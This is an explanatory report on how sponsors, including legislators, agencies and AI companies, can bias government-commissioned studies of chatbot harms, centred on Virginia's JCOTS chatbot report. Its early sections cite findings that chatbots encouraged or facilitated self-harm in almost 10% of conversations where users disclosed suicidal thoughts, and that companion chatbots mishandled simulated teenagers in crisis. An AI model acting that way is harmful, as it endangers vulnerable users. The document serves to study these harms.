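# Protecting government-commissioned studies of AI harms from sponsor influence

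## What a mandated study of AI harm is and who has a stake in it

A mandated study is research that a law orders a public body to carry out or commission, usually on a stated topic, by a stated date and for a named recipient. Legislators tend to order one when they are considering restricting a product but do not yet know enough about it. Chatbots are a current example. About half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use them, according to surveys cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature by the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). By November 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Legislators in 34 states proposed around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and one bill in the US Congress would order a four-year federal study of chatbots and children's mental health.

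Those who commission such a study, pay for it or control something it needs, such as data, often have an interest in the result. This report calls any party that does a sponsor. A company that holds the chat logs a study needs is therefore a sponsor even if it pays nothing. So is a legislator who asks for research on a product's harms after introducing a bill to ban the product.

A harm study examines what AI products do to people or society, while a safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour. JCOTS describes a 2026 harm study in which researchers reviewed more than 390,000 messages from 19 chatbot users who said that long use had done them severe psychological harm. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. In a 2025 safety evaluation, researchers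 simulated adolescents in crisis, some of them suicidal, in conversations with 25 consumer chatbots. The 15 marketed as companions handled the crises worse than the 10 general assistants.

The evaluators needed only products that anyone can use, while the researchers in the harm study needed people to hand over private conversations. Because those researchers recruited users who already reported harm, their percentages cannot show how common such harm is. The evaluation shows how a chatbot answers a simulated teenager, but not what happens to real teenagers.

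### From the law to the report

Legislators set the question, and their wording can determine much of what a study covers. In 2026 Virginia's legislature, the General Assembly, directed JCOTS to evaluate a framework for independent verification organisations, bodies that would check AI models against safety standards. The order is in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), and its full terms are in a packet of meeting papers that begins with JCOTS's *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026). Legislators listed six matters to consider, from the "nature and magnitude of risks" to the cost for the state, but did not include the models' benefits. They gave JCOTS until 1 November 2026 to report to the chairs of four committees. For a broader AI study, they turned to the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the legislature's nonpartisan research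 body. The preamble to the resolution requesting that study, published by JLARC (2026), mentions gains in productivity and government services as well as discrimination and deepfakes.

An agency then specifies which users and outcomes to study, how long the study will run and what its budget will be. This step is probably the executive branch's best chance to influence the study. Officials who oppose regulation can ask for a study too small or too short to detect anything, and officials who favour it can ask for a collection of bad cases. Legislators may also get a second look. In May 2026, staff took the lawmakers overseeing the JLARC study through the work plan, according to WTVR's *Virginia lawmakers study AI risks and potential new regulations* (2026). Such briefings are ordinary oversight, but they also give lawmakers an opportunity to ask for changes.

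Next the agency chooses researchers, either its own staff or a contractor. For the verification study, JCOTS planned a university contract. Contractors have a reason to please the agency because it decides who gets the next contract. Researchers can also hold positions of their own. Moore, Lin and Ong (2026), who had studied people harmed by AI companions, asked in testimony for limits on chatbots that present themselves as sentient and for mandatory disclosure of safety protocols. Their views may follow from what they found, but an agency that knows a team's views can choose that team for the answer it expects to get. One remedy is adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each possible result would mean.

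The researchers must then get data, which puts companies in a strong position. Kira Allmann, the chief policy analyst at JCOTS, says in *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (Hendrix, 2026) that private companies hold much of the critical information and that independent researchers have no access to it. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, writes that much of what is known about people's interactions with chatbots comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. A company can refuse a request for data, or grant only the part that looks harmless. Independent data access means that the data holder cannot refuse or limit access because it dislikes the likely findings.

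Even with good data, an analysis involves many defensible choices, and a researcher can pick the ones that give a wanted result. This is called analytic flexibility. JCOTS cites a study of chatbots built to treat mental illness in which depression and anxiety eased after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three months. A researcher who chose the end date after seeing the results could report either that the treatment works or that it doesn't. A report could also lead with either of two findings from a survey of teenagers by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children's safety. About a third of those who had used AI companions had felt uncomfortable with something the product said or did, and nearly 40% of users said they had applied social skills practised with the AI in real relationships.

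Preregistration narrows these choices by having researchers publish a time-stamped record of their questions, methods and planned analysis before they know the results. In a registered report, outside reviewers assess the plan and a journal accepts the study for publication before any results exist.

A draft usually goes back to the agency, where officials can correct errors or ask for a softer or stronger summary. In surveys, some researchers on government contracts have reported such requests. Someone then releases the report or withholds it, and someone decides how to respond to it. At JCOTS, staff write the recommendations and legislators vote on them. According to JCOTS's *Joint Commission on Technology and Science Annual Report* (2025), members voted on 18 recommendations that year and endorsed ten as bills and one as a budget amendment.

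### Why the pressure runs both ways

Several of the people with influence over a mandated study of AI harm would prefer that it find harm, whereas most worries about sponsors concern companies that want their product cleared.

| Sponsor | What it controls | Result that would suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators who have backed a restriction | The question, the deadline, the vote on recommendations | Clear harm, found before the next session |
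| An executive that favours regulation | The specification, the choice of researchers, comments on the draft | Harm that calls for new powers |
| An executive that opposes regulation | The same, and sometimes other funding | Little harm, or no clear answer |
| AI companies | Usage data and access to products | Little harm, or no clear answer |
| Researchers | The analysis and the wording | Whatever leads to more work |

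Sponsors that oppose new rules and sponsors that want them have different ways to influence a study. A sponsor that opposes rules seldom needs a false result, because an inconclusive one is enough, and small samples and short follow-up produce inconclusive results without any tampering. Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, two academics whom JCOTS quotes, argue that companies in several fields have used the difficulty of getting scientific answers to delay accountability. A sponsor that wants rules has more to prove, so it has a reason to look for people who have already suffered, count mild discomfort as harm, or treat a correlation as proof of cause. It can also concede that the science is unsettled and argue that legislators should act anyway.

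Elected executives have also opposed some state AI legislation. Glenn Youngkin, then Virginia's governor, vetoed an earlier AI bill as too "rigid", according to the Royal Examiner's *Virginia Lawmaker Wants Guardrails for Minors Interacting With Chatbots*. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws it considered onerous, and raised the possibility of withdrawing federal broadband money from states that passed them. Allmann told Hendrix that this had a "dramatic chilling effect" in Virginia, where most or all of the session's AI bills stalled. Because the order made an exception for child safety, several states turned to bills about minors. Research requested to support those bills would then also focus on children, whether or not they are most at risk.

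### Virginia's chatbot report

Two of the stalled bills led to the JCOTS report on chatbots. Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado's HB 635 would have banned companion chatbots for minors if they could, among other things, encourage self-harm or engage in erotic conversation. Senator Durant's SB 796 would have required large operators to report deaths and suicide attempts linked to their chatbots to the state's attorney general within 15 days. The House technology committee put off HB 635 on 9 February 2026, according to the bill tracker PRIA. The Senate passed SB 796 by 39 votes to 1, but the same House committee put it off on 2 March, according to the Virginia House of Delegates' *Communications, Technology and Innovation Committee Agenda* (2026).

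Both bills then went to JCOTS by letter. No statute ordered the report, so it closely resembles a mandated study but isn't strictly one. Allmann had no statutory list of questions, and she told Hendrix her remit was "pretty broad". But she described the question as how to legislate to mitigate the harms, which assumes there are harms to mitigate.

The report's recipients had a stake in it. Delegate Cliff Hayes chairs both JCOTS and the House committee that put off the two bills. An undated membership list in the Virginia General Assembly's *Interim Studies & Commission Listings* includes Maldonado, who wrote one of the bills and may therefore have received the report. The Royal Examiner reported that Hayes and Maldonado had both publicly called for guardrails before the session.

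Allmann, an anthropologist and one of two full-time staff members, wrote the report herself. She reviewed academic and other literature and interviewed stakeholders, but collected no new data from chatbot users. The people she thanks include representatives of two trade associations, for computer and video-game companies, and of campaign groups such as Mothers Against Media Addiction. She also thanks Marissa Edmund of the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, who had already commented on SB 796 in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 03/02/2026 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026). Allmann therefore heard from interested parties on several sides, but she tends to credit what she learned from them to "stakeholders" in general, which makes it hard to tell who made which point.

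She is frank about the evidence. She found little support for population-level causal links between the design of chatbots and emotional harm, and noted that many studies had small or unrepresentative samples and covered short periods. This applied to the studies that found benefits as well as to those that found harm. She nevertheless concluded that the "observable risks" justified legislation, partly because years of waiting for firm evidence on social media had let harms accumulate. She recommended reintroducing chatbot legislation on six principles:

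- mitigate extreme harms for all users;
- target design features and not content;
- require transparency, so that independent researchers have something to work with;
- give users choice, with protective settings as the default;
- review the effects of the law once it is in force;
- consult the communities affected, including young people.

The report partly gave its sponsors what they wanted, since its conclusion suited a chair and a bill's author who already favoured guardrails. But Allmann also departed from the bills. She found documented harm among adults as well as minors, rejected the distinction between companion and general-purpose chatbots that HB 635 relied on, and declined to back any particular method of checking ages. JCOTS also doesn't endorse every bill it receives. At the same August meeting it considered a study of a bill on age checks in app stores, and its executive director,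 Jodi Kuhn, said "we are not recommending anything specifically" (Cline, 2026, *Va. lawmakers consider digital protections for children*). The part of the chatbot report most open to influence is probably its judgement of how much evidence is enough to act on, which a reader could dispute while accepting all of Allmann's findings.

The researcher also has a mild stake in the study. Allmann's policy options include two further assignments for JCOTS, one to evaluate the data that companies would have to report and the other to study how to involve the public in online safety law. She told Hendrix she would be excited to do the second kind of work. Both proposals are sensible, and nothing suggests that they influenced her findings. A private contractor whose income depended on such follow-up work would have a stronger motive to recommend it.

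Allmann presented the report on 5 August. The agenda scheduled votes on two other studies that day (JCOTS, 2026), but the vote on hers did not take place until October. Lawmakers then approved priorities centred on child safety, parental controls and mental health risks (Thompson, 2026, *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots*), although Allmann had argued for protecting users of every age. Days later, as JLARC presented its own recommendations, Hayes said that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027 (Kutner, 2026, *Delegate*).

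## How far findings follow the company that pays

The sponsorship effect is the tendency of studies to favour whoever paid for them more than similar studies with other funding do. The best measurements come from medicine, since reports of drug trials usually name the funder and the trials are alike enough to compare. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues wrote the main review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. They pooled 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other funding. Sismondo, who co-wrote an earlier version of the review, says in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021) that these papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

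Lundh and colleagues report their results as risk ratios. A risk ratio here is the share of sponsored studies with a given feature, such as a result that favours the product, divided by the share of independent studies with that feature. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favour the product, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies do (50 × 1.27 = 63.5). If 20 of every 100 independent studies do, the same ratio gives about 25. The confidence interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference between the groups.

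| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The effect is modest. In the first example, 50 of the 64 favourable sponsored studies would probably have been favourable whoever funded them, so company money is a reason to give a study less weight but hardly to ignore it. Some of the bias is in how the results are written up. If conclusions matched results in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in only about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones.

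The review has very little evidence on harms, which matter most here. Lundh and colleagues describe the harms results of sponsored and other studies as similar, but they had only four papers and rated the evidence as very low quality. The confidence interval is compatible with sponsored studies finding a product safe anywhere from a third less often than other studies to nearly three times as often.

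Research on food and drink comes closer to the question. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. Industry alone funded 16 of the 35 intervention studies. None of those 16 reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding made no difference, all seven would fall outside the industry group by chance less than 1% of the time. These are small numbers from one area of nutrition, but they suggest that sponsorship affects findings of harm as well as findings of benefit.

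### Why quality checks miss it

Reviewers of medical evidence routinely check each trial for risk of bias. They look at whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the assignment in advance, followed patients to the end and kept them from knowing which treatment they got (blinding). Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored trials did as well as others on most of these checks and better on blinding, and concluded that differences in the factors that standard checks measure cannot explain the industry bias.

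Much of a sponsor's influence comes before or after the steps that reviewers check. Sismondo lists choices a company can make when designing a trial, including the dose, the patients, the length and the comparison treatment. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be flawless and still leave out the rival drug that doctors would otherwise prescribe. Reviewers who check individual trials also learn nothing about trials the company never published. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) that there was no validated way to detect these "subtle but systematic biases".

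Sismondo notes that drug companies spend 70–75% of their trial budgets on contract research firms, and that they often control most of the rest of the process too, from the statistics to the first draft. The Cochrane ratios therefore measure the effect of control over research at least as much as the effect of money, which limits how far they carry over to other fields. The effect might be smaller if a company gave a university a grant and then left it alone, while a company that controlled the data or the design could perhaps get the full effect without paying anything.

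### Do companies just back winners?

Sponsored studies could report more favourable results and still be correct. A drug company pays for large trials of drugs that did well in small ones, so its trials ought to succeed more often than a university's trials of drugs that are unlikely to work.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders, such as either drug's maker or a government. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than in trials of the same combination of drugs without that sponsorship, according to Drug Discovery News, and was 43% more likely to show a statistically significant improvement. Companies' skill at picking good drugs cannot explain the difference, because the drugs are the same.

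The trials' recorded characteristics and patients explained little of the effect, although Oostrom had first suspected the trials' design. She attributes most of it to publication bias, in which a manufacturer's trial is more likely to reach a journal if its drug does well. She told ScienceBlog that this pattern seemed weaker with other funders, and that adding some of the unpublished trials cut the effect by 20%.

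Not every field shows the effect. *Industry-funded versus non-profit-funded critical care research* (Cristea, 2018) found no evidence that industry-funded trials in intensive care gave more favourable results. In surgery the record is mixed. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 earlier studies, of which five found an association and six did not. The only two that had searched for trials systematically were among the six. Fields may differ partly because of what they measure. Intensive care trials often count deaths, which leave little room for interpretation, whereas psychiatric trials usually rely on symptom scores. If that is right, studies of loneliness or emotional dependence on chatbots would be open to sponsor influence in the same way as psychiatric trials.

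### School programmes

Education research is closer to the kind of study a legislature orders, because it deals with children, schools and social outcomes. US federal law encourages schools to buy programmes with evidence behind them, so a favourable evaluation helps to sell a product.

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared independent evaluations of education programmes with evaluations of the same programmes that the developers had carried out or paid for. The data came from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database of education evaluations. Effect sizes, which express pupils' gains as a fraction of the normal spread of scores, were on average 1.7 times as large in the developers' evaluations, after adjustment for other features of the studies and programmes. At that ratio, a programme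 with an effect size of 0.10 in an independent evaluation would have one of 0.17 in the developer's, a difference that could easily change which of two reading programmes a district buys.

Because the comparison is within programmes, it again rules out better products as the explanation. But a developer may train the teachers more thoroughly or choose schools where the programme fits well, and then the larger gains would be genuine but hard for an ordinary school to repeat. Wolf and colleagues say that the cause is unclear, though they found some evidence that developers leave disappointing results unpublished. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that she thought there were some cases of fraud but not "across the board". Developers believe in their products and want a study that shows them at their best.

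Wolf and colleagues point out that independent evaluators have less chance to suppress findings, because the government or foundation that paid them expects a report. A mandated study has some of the same protection, since the law specifies who must receive the report and by when. But the researchers who carry it out will also review earlier work, and that review will still lack any studies that were suppressed.

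### Company ties in research on social media

Nobody has yet measured a sponsorship effect for technology as Lundh and colleagues did for drugs, but Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) have measured how many researchers have ties to the companies. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, they collected 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They then searched public records for links between the 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google and Microsoft, which all own social media platforms. They counted funding, employment and joint work with company staff if it fell within the three to five years for which the journals ask authors to declare interests.

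By this test, 49% of the articles had at least one author with a tie that the journal's rules would cover. Readers could have identified only 20% of the articles as linked to industry from what was printed in them, including affiliations and acknowledgements. Among the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties.

Ties were more common among editors and named peer reviewers than among authors. The team identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34% of these editors had ties, compared with 21% of authors. None of the papers disclosed an editor's tie. Editors with ties handled papers by their own recent co-authors in 11% of cases, while the team found no such cases among independent editors. Few peer reviewers reveal their names, but of the 82 who did, about 30% had recent ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate from these figures that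 about 80% of the articles had a company tie somewhere among the authors, editors and reviewers. That estimate is less certain than the other figures because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who gave their names.

The count of ties may well be too low. When the team tested its method against editors' CVs, public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. But a tie does not necessarily mean influence. The most common kind was past collaboration, so an author who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher counts the same as one who has received Meta funding for a decade. The study also did not examine whether authors with ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies. It shows that a sponsorship effect could be widespread in this field and that readers would struggle to spot it.

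The team sorted the articles into five topics and did find that industry ties were spread unevenly among them. Articles about how users share misinformation had more ties than expected, and many of them described experiments on people passing on false headlines. Articles on platform dynamics, such as how information moves through a network, had fewer. Research on platform dynamics is more likely than research on users to implicate a platform's design. Articles on mental health, the subject closest to the proposed chatbot studies, had about the expected share of ties.

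Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot show that industry funding caused the difference. Companies may have drawn scientists towards research on users, or supported scientists who were already doing it.

### How honest studies add up to a slanted literature

Which of those explanations is true matters little to someone reading the literature as a whole. An earlier article, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), uses the term "industrial selection" for cases where a company funds scientists whose methods or views already suit it and then does not interfere with their work.

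Suppose ten honest teams are studying whether a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier. Five run experiments in which teenagers give up the chatbot for two weeks, and they seldom find any change. The other five follow teenagers for years, and they often find harm. If each team publishes one paper, the literature is evenly split. Now suppose the company funds the first five teams without influencing what they write, and each can afford to publish three papers. There are then 15 papers from the short experiments and five from the long-term studies, and a legislator's adviser who counts them will report that most research finds little harm.

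It would be hard to accuse the company of wrongdoing, because it could say that it was paying for rigour. Randomised experiments are better than surveys at ruling out the possibility that teenagers turn to chatbots because they are already lonely. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that experiments with short breaks from a product can miss harms that take years to build up and that a few weeks without it may not undo. Both points are reasonable. An agency that wanted to find harm could also influence the findings, by funding only the teams that recruit distressed users.

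The effect of choosing whom to fund also compounds over time, because scientists with grants publish more, win promotion and become the editors and reviewers of other people's work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from heart medicine, where drug companies backed researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective, and some of those researchers became prominent because of that funding. In the 2026 data, the 10% of authors with the most company support accounted for 79% of the total, and authors with six or more articles in the sample almost always had company ties.

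A company can also pay for sound research on causes of a problem other than its own product. Coca-Cola has funded work on inactivity and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of research projects sponsored by the food industry concerned lack of physical activity and 10% concerned the consumption of highly processed food. Inactivity does contribute to obesity, so the research on it may all be accurate. The technology equivalent is research on users' habits and mindsets instead of product design. A study of chatbots could likewise neglect the product's role if it examined only which teenagers are vulnerable, and not which features keep them talking.

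The choice of statistical test can also skew results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold for significance (p < 0.1) in one study of the platform's benefits to well-being. In a study of the 2020 US election, Meta and academics used a stricter method, correcting for the number of comparisons they made. Leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% drop in votes for Trump, but the correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076. The result therefore did not count as significant, though it would have under the lenient threshold. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, but the standard of proof was lower for the findings that favored Meta.

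### What AI companies study about themselves

There are no ratios yet for AI companies, only reports about particular decisions. Gizmodo, summarising a Wired article, describes a dispute over OpenAI's economic research. The company had reportedly become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace, and at least two employees had left over it. One of them, Tom Cunningham, reportedly wrote in a parting message that the team was in effect acting as the company's advocacy arm. He now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

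A New York Times report by Jasmine Sun, summarised in Saunders' *AI Politics 13*, gave more detail in spring 2026. Anonymous sources told Sun that Chris Lehane, a lobbyist who joined OpenAI in 2024, had stopped or sidelined several research projects. The projects covered AI's environmental impact, gender and urban-rural gaps in ChatGPT use, how ChatGPT steers users' career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane told Sun on the record that the company wanted "applied physics, not theoretical physics". According to Saunders, Lehane did not deny that some kinds of research had lost priority.

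Nobody outside the company knows what those projects would have found. A firm can have good reasons to drop a forecast of the distant economic future, but it is harder to think of a scientific reason to drop a simple count of who uses the product. The allegation also fits the pattern in drugs and education, where much of the bias seems to come from studies that are never published. Tension over internal research at OpenAI has continued. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company fired the three in October 2026. The researchers blamed its corporate interests, while OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

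Anthropic has published some unflattering results about its own model, Claude. Saunders mentions one study in which users regretted personal decisions they had handed over to Claude, and another in which junior engineers who used it worked not much faster and understood their work less well. Publishing such results is better than withholding them, but Saunders points out that doing so is part of Anthropic's brand. A company that markets itself as careful can benefit from evidence that AI needs care, so publishing bad results doesn't make it a disinterested source.

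Companies also choose which outsiders to support. OpenAI brings academic economists onto its research team part-time to lead their own work. Nothing suggests that these economists shade their findings, but industrial selection requires only that the company pick them. In December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI safety and well-being, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000. Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, compare these grants with the median research grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health, which was $642,918 in 2024. They argue that studies this small will inevitably be inconclusive, and that the company is holding back the usage records that would help most. "Inevitably" is too strong, since nobody had yet carried out the studies and $100,000 can pay for a useful pilot. But small studies of a rare harm such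 as suicide will mostly be inconclusive, which benefits a company facing lawsuits.

Matias and Epps also point out that company funding can keep people from taking part in studies, even when it doesn't bias the results. In their own research, bereaved families who blamed technology companies refused to talk to scientists who took money from those companies. Without such families, a study of chatbots and suicide would lack some of its most important witnesses.

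### Disclosure

The usual remedy is to make researchers declare their interests. This takes little effort, and it can help readers discount a paper, editors find a reviewer without ties, and public funders direct money to independent teams. Social media researchers mostly don't do it. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its awards or fellowships, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues could find only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. They do not think researchers are hiding anything. Some researchers named a company as a funder and then declared no competing interests, presumably because they did not regard the funding as one.

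Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to ask about interests several times during publication, audit past papers, share a database of ties and punish failures to disclose, by retraction if necessary. In 2026 they added that independent authors should say exactly which ties they lack, because the standard competing-interests statement now means so little. Their own declaration is a fair model, since it mentions a $50,000 Meta grant that named one of them but gave that person no money, and conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for.

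Even complete disclosure would not solve most of the problem. A reader who learns that Meta funded a study still doesn't know how much to discount it, and the Cochrane ratios are averages that may be far off in any one case. The reader also can't learn from a declaration which studies a company shelved or which teams it chose not to fund.

An agency that commissions a study of AI harm can get better information about researchers' company ties than journals do. It could require every bidder to submit a full CV and a list of company ties from the past five years, check the list against the CV, and publish the list with the report. It would then have to decide which ties to allow. Excluding everyone who had ever worked with a technology company would rule out many of the most experienced researchers and most of those who have handled company data.

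## How governments lean on the research they commission

An agency that commissions research has its own interest in the result, and checking researchers for company ties does not address that. Officials and politicians lean on researchers when they try to steer commissioned work towards politically useful findings. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from evaluations of governments' own programmes, where the useful finding is that the programme works. In a study of AI harm, which finding is useful depends on whether the officials favour regulation.

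The LSE GV314 Group, in *Evaluation under contract* (2014), surveyed British academics who had recently done research for government. The group consisted of Edward Page, a professor of public policy at the London School of Economics, with colleagues and students from an undergraduate course. They took the names of academics from 215 government-commissioned reports and added more from university websites. Of the 357 people they reached by email, 204 (57%) replied. They also interviewed 22 researchers. The survey doesn't include commercial consultants because none had answered the group's first approaches. This may matter, since a consultant usually has more to lose than a professor if a department hires someone else.

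The group sorted relations between governments and researchers by whether the government pressures the researchers and whether they give in and produce the supportive report it wants.

| | Researchers buckle | Researchers hold firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Government leans** | Servitude | Resistance |
| **Government does not lean** | Docility | Collegiality |

Docility is the hardest of these to detect because when researchers write what they guess the client would like, there are no emails asking for changes.

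### Setting the questions

Departments had a clear idea of the precise questions in 45% of cases, left the questions to the researchers in 27%, and worked them out with the researchers in 26%. Of the 80 reports where the department set the questions, 50% broadly supported its policy, compared with 23% of the 43 where the researchers set them. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

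Respondents described several ways a study's specification can produce a result. In one experiment, officials would not let the team compare the government's scheme with a realistic control group. In another study, civil servants replaced the sample of case studies with one that gave more space to people who sympathised with the policy. One interviewee said the department had made clear from the start that the report should show the programme was cost-effective. An agency could similarly influence a chatbot study by choosing the comparison group. Teenagers who use chatbots heavily will probably look healthier when compared with heavy users of another app than with teenagers who use neither.

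A department can also get a flattering answer by paying for a weak study. The group cites work by Salisbury and colleagues on evaluations of English health policy, in which budgets, timetables and prescribed methods pushed evaluators towards satisfaction ratings and service providers' comments. Both tend to make a policy look better than a randomised trial would.

However, departments were not randomly assigned to set the questions or leave them to academics. A department might write a tight specification for a programme it has good reason to think is working, and let academics choose the questions for one that is widely known to be doing badly. Academics who choose their own questions may also look for faults. An unbiased set of studies might therefore have found a figure other than 23%.

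If the gap arose only because officials dictated the questions, reports with jointly written questions should fall between the other two groups, but 57% of these 44 reports supported the policy. With so few reports, the difference between 50% and 57% could easily be chance. Still, the result suggests that having researchers help write the questions isn't enough to remove whatever causes the gap.

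Some evidence also suggests that departments are willing to test their own policies. By the group's count, 71% of the 215 reports dealt with pilot schemes or policies less than three years old, so departments were mostly examining their own work rather than a predecessor's. But 49% of respondents disagreed that government was often prepared to risk commissioning research that might show up shortcomings, while 31% agreed.

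### Supervision and drafts

Once a study was under way, most researchers had few complaints. Roughly 73% thought they had about the right amount of contact with officials, and 17% thought they had too much. Those who thought they had too much wrote supportive reports slightly less often than the rest.

Officials asked 52% of respondents for substantial changes to their drafts. The survey defined these as changes affecting the interpretation of findings or the weight given to them. Of the 89 researchers who received such requests, 74% reached a compromise, 20% made the changes as requested and 5% refused.

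These requests did not lead to more supportive reports. Among researchers who had received no request, 46% wrote a supportive report, compared with 52% of those who compromised and 15% of those who did as officials asked, a group of only 13. Officials presumably ask for changes mainly when they dislike a draft, which could help explain the 15%. If a request turned a harsh draft into a mildly critical one, the survey would count it as critical either way. So requests seldom turned criticism into support, but the survey didn't measure how much they softened it.

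Many respondents said they compromised on wording but not on substance. That distinction may understate how much the wording and placement of a result matter. One researcher produced a set of figures because an official thought they would flatter the programme. When they didn't, the department's team emailed and phoned four or five times a day to demand their removal. The figures stayed in the report but not in the executive summary, which is all that many ministers and journalists will read.

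The group also counted how many of three signs of pressure each respondent reported: official involvement in the questions, too much contact, and requests to change the draft. Only 30 of 173 respondents reported none. Among those who reported two or three, 50% wrote supportive reports, compared with about 42% of those who reported one or none. If pressure made no difference, a gap at least this big would still occur about a third of the time (p = 0.34).

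This is good evidence against the idea that governments can buy the conclusions they want, but weaker evidence that their pressure is harmless. The test combines the one stage that seems to matter with two that seem not to, and a sample of 173 people is too small to rule out a real difference of eight percentage points. The answers are also self-reported, and the LSE GV314 Group point out that academics have an interest in appearing to resist pressure even when they don't.

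In his summary of the project, Page gives two reasons why government pressure might have so little effect. Academics damage their careers if they seem to be for sale, and government departments employ research managers who stand between researchers and the people responsible for the policy. Several respondents described these managers as allies. They had more trouble with policy officials and with people who ran the programme being evaluated. One researcher had to discuss critical findings at meetings attended by people whose livelihoods depended on the scheme. An AI company with a place on the steering group of a chatbot study would have a similar stake in the findings.

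### How common pressure is

Evaluators elsewhere have also reported frequent pressure. *Policy research under pressure*, a journal article on a Dutch case, summarises an anonymous survey of American Evaluation Association members by Morris and Clark (2013). Of 950 respondents, 42% had encountered pressure to misrepresent findings, and 70% of those (about 29% of all respondents) had encountered it in more than one evaluation.

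These figures are shares of people, not of studies. An evaluator with a long career has had many chances to meet a difficult client, so the 42% figure does not mean that clients try to distort 42% of evaluations. Some of the clients were probably charities or foundations rather than governments. Morris and Clark also warn that people tend to remember responding to pressure better than they did, a problem that also affects the British answers.

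### The WODC affair

The Dutch case offers better evidence because investigators could read the emails. The WODC is a research centre inside the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, formally independent but staffed by civil servants. It has about 100 staff and publishes around 90 reports a year, most by outside researchers under contract. In December 2017 the television programme *Nieuwsuur* revealed a WODC employee's internal complaint about interference in studies of drugs policy. According to the programme, researchers had changed unwelcome conclusions and reworded research questions at officials' request.

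The minister set up three inquiries. One checked whether the drugs studies were sound, and another examined how the ministry had handled the complaint. The third, led by the academic Marc Hertogh, investigated relations between the centre and the ministry's policy staff, and published its findings in *Ongemakkelijk onderzoek* ("Uncomfortable research"; Onderzoekscommissie WODC II, 2019). The committee opened a hotline, held 65 interviews and reviewed the correspondence on four studies. It also invited 1,888 people to take a survey, and 673 completed it.

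Of the WODC staff who answered the survey, 29% said they had experienced unwanted influence from ministry officials in the previous two years. So did 23% of outside researchers and 24% of members of the supervisory committees, the panels of experts and officials that oversee each study. Ministry staff reported noticing much less of it. The percentages are rough because the response rate was only 36%. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but the investigating committee also found that some potential informants kept quiet because they feared their employer would identify them.

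Respondents disagreed about whether the pressure worked. About 3% of WODC and ministry staff said they had known researchers to adjust results for policy reasons, compared with about 9% of outside researchers and supervisory committee members. Of the 23 WODC staff who answered questions about a particular incident, 14 said it had no consequences. But 7 of 42 outside researchers and 20 of 77 committee members said the incident they described had changed the study's findings.

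Onderzoekscommissie WODC II concluded that undue influence had probably affected at least a few studies, mostly on politically sensitive subjects, but found no sign of large-scale changes. From the survey, the committee identified 25 studies from 1999 to 2018 in which respondents reported attempts at influence. The true number may be higher, since the committee could not trace every example. The centre produced about 1,640 studies between 2000 and 2017.

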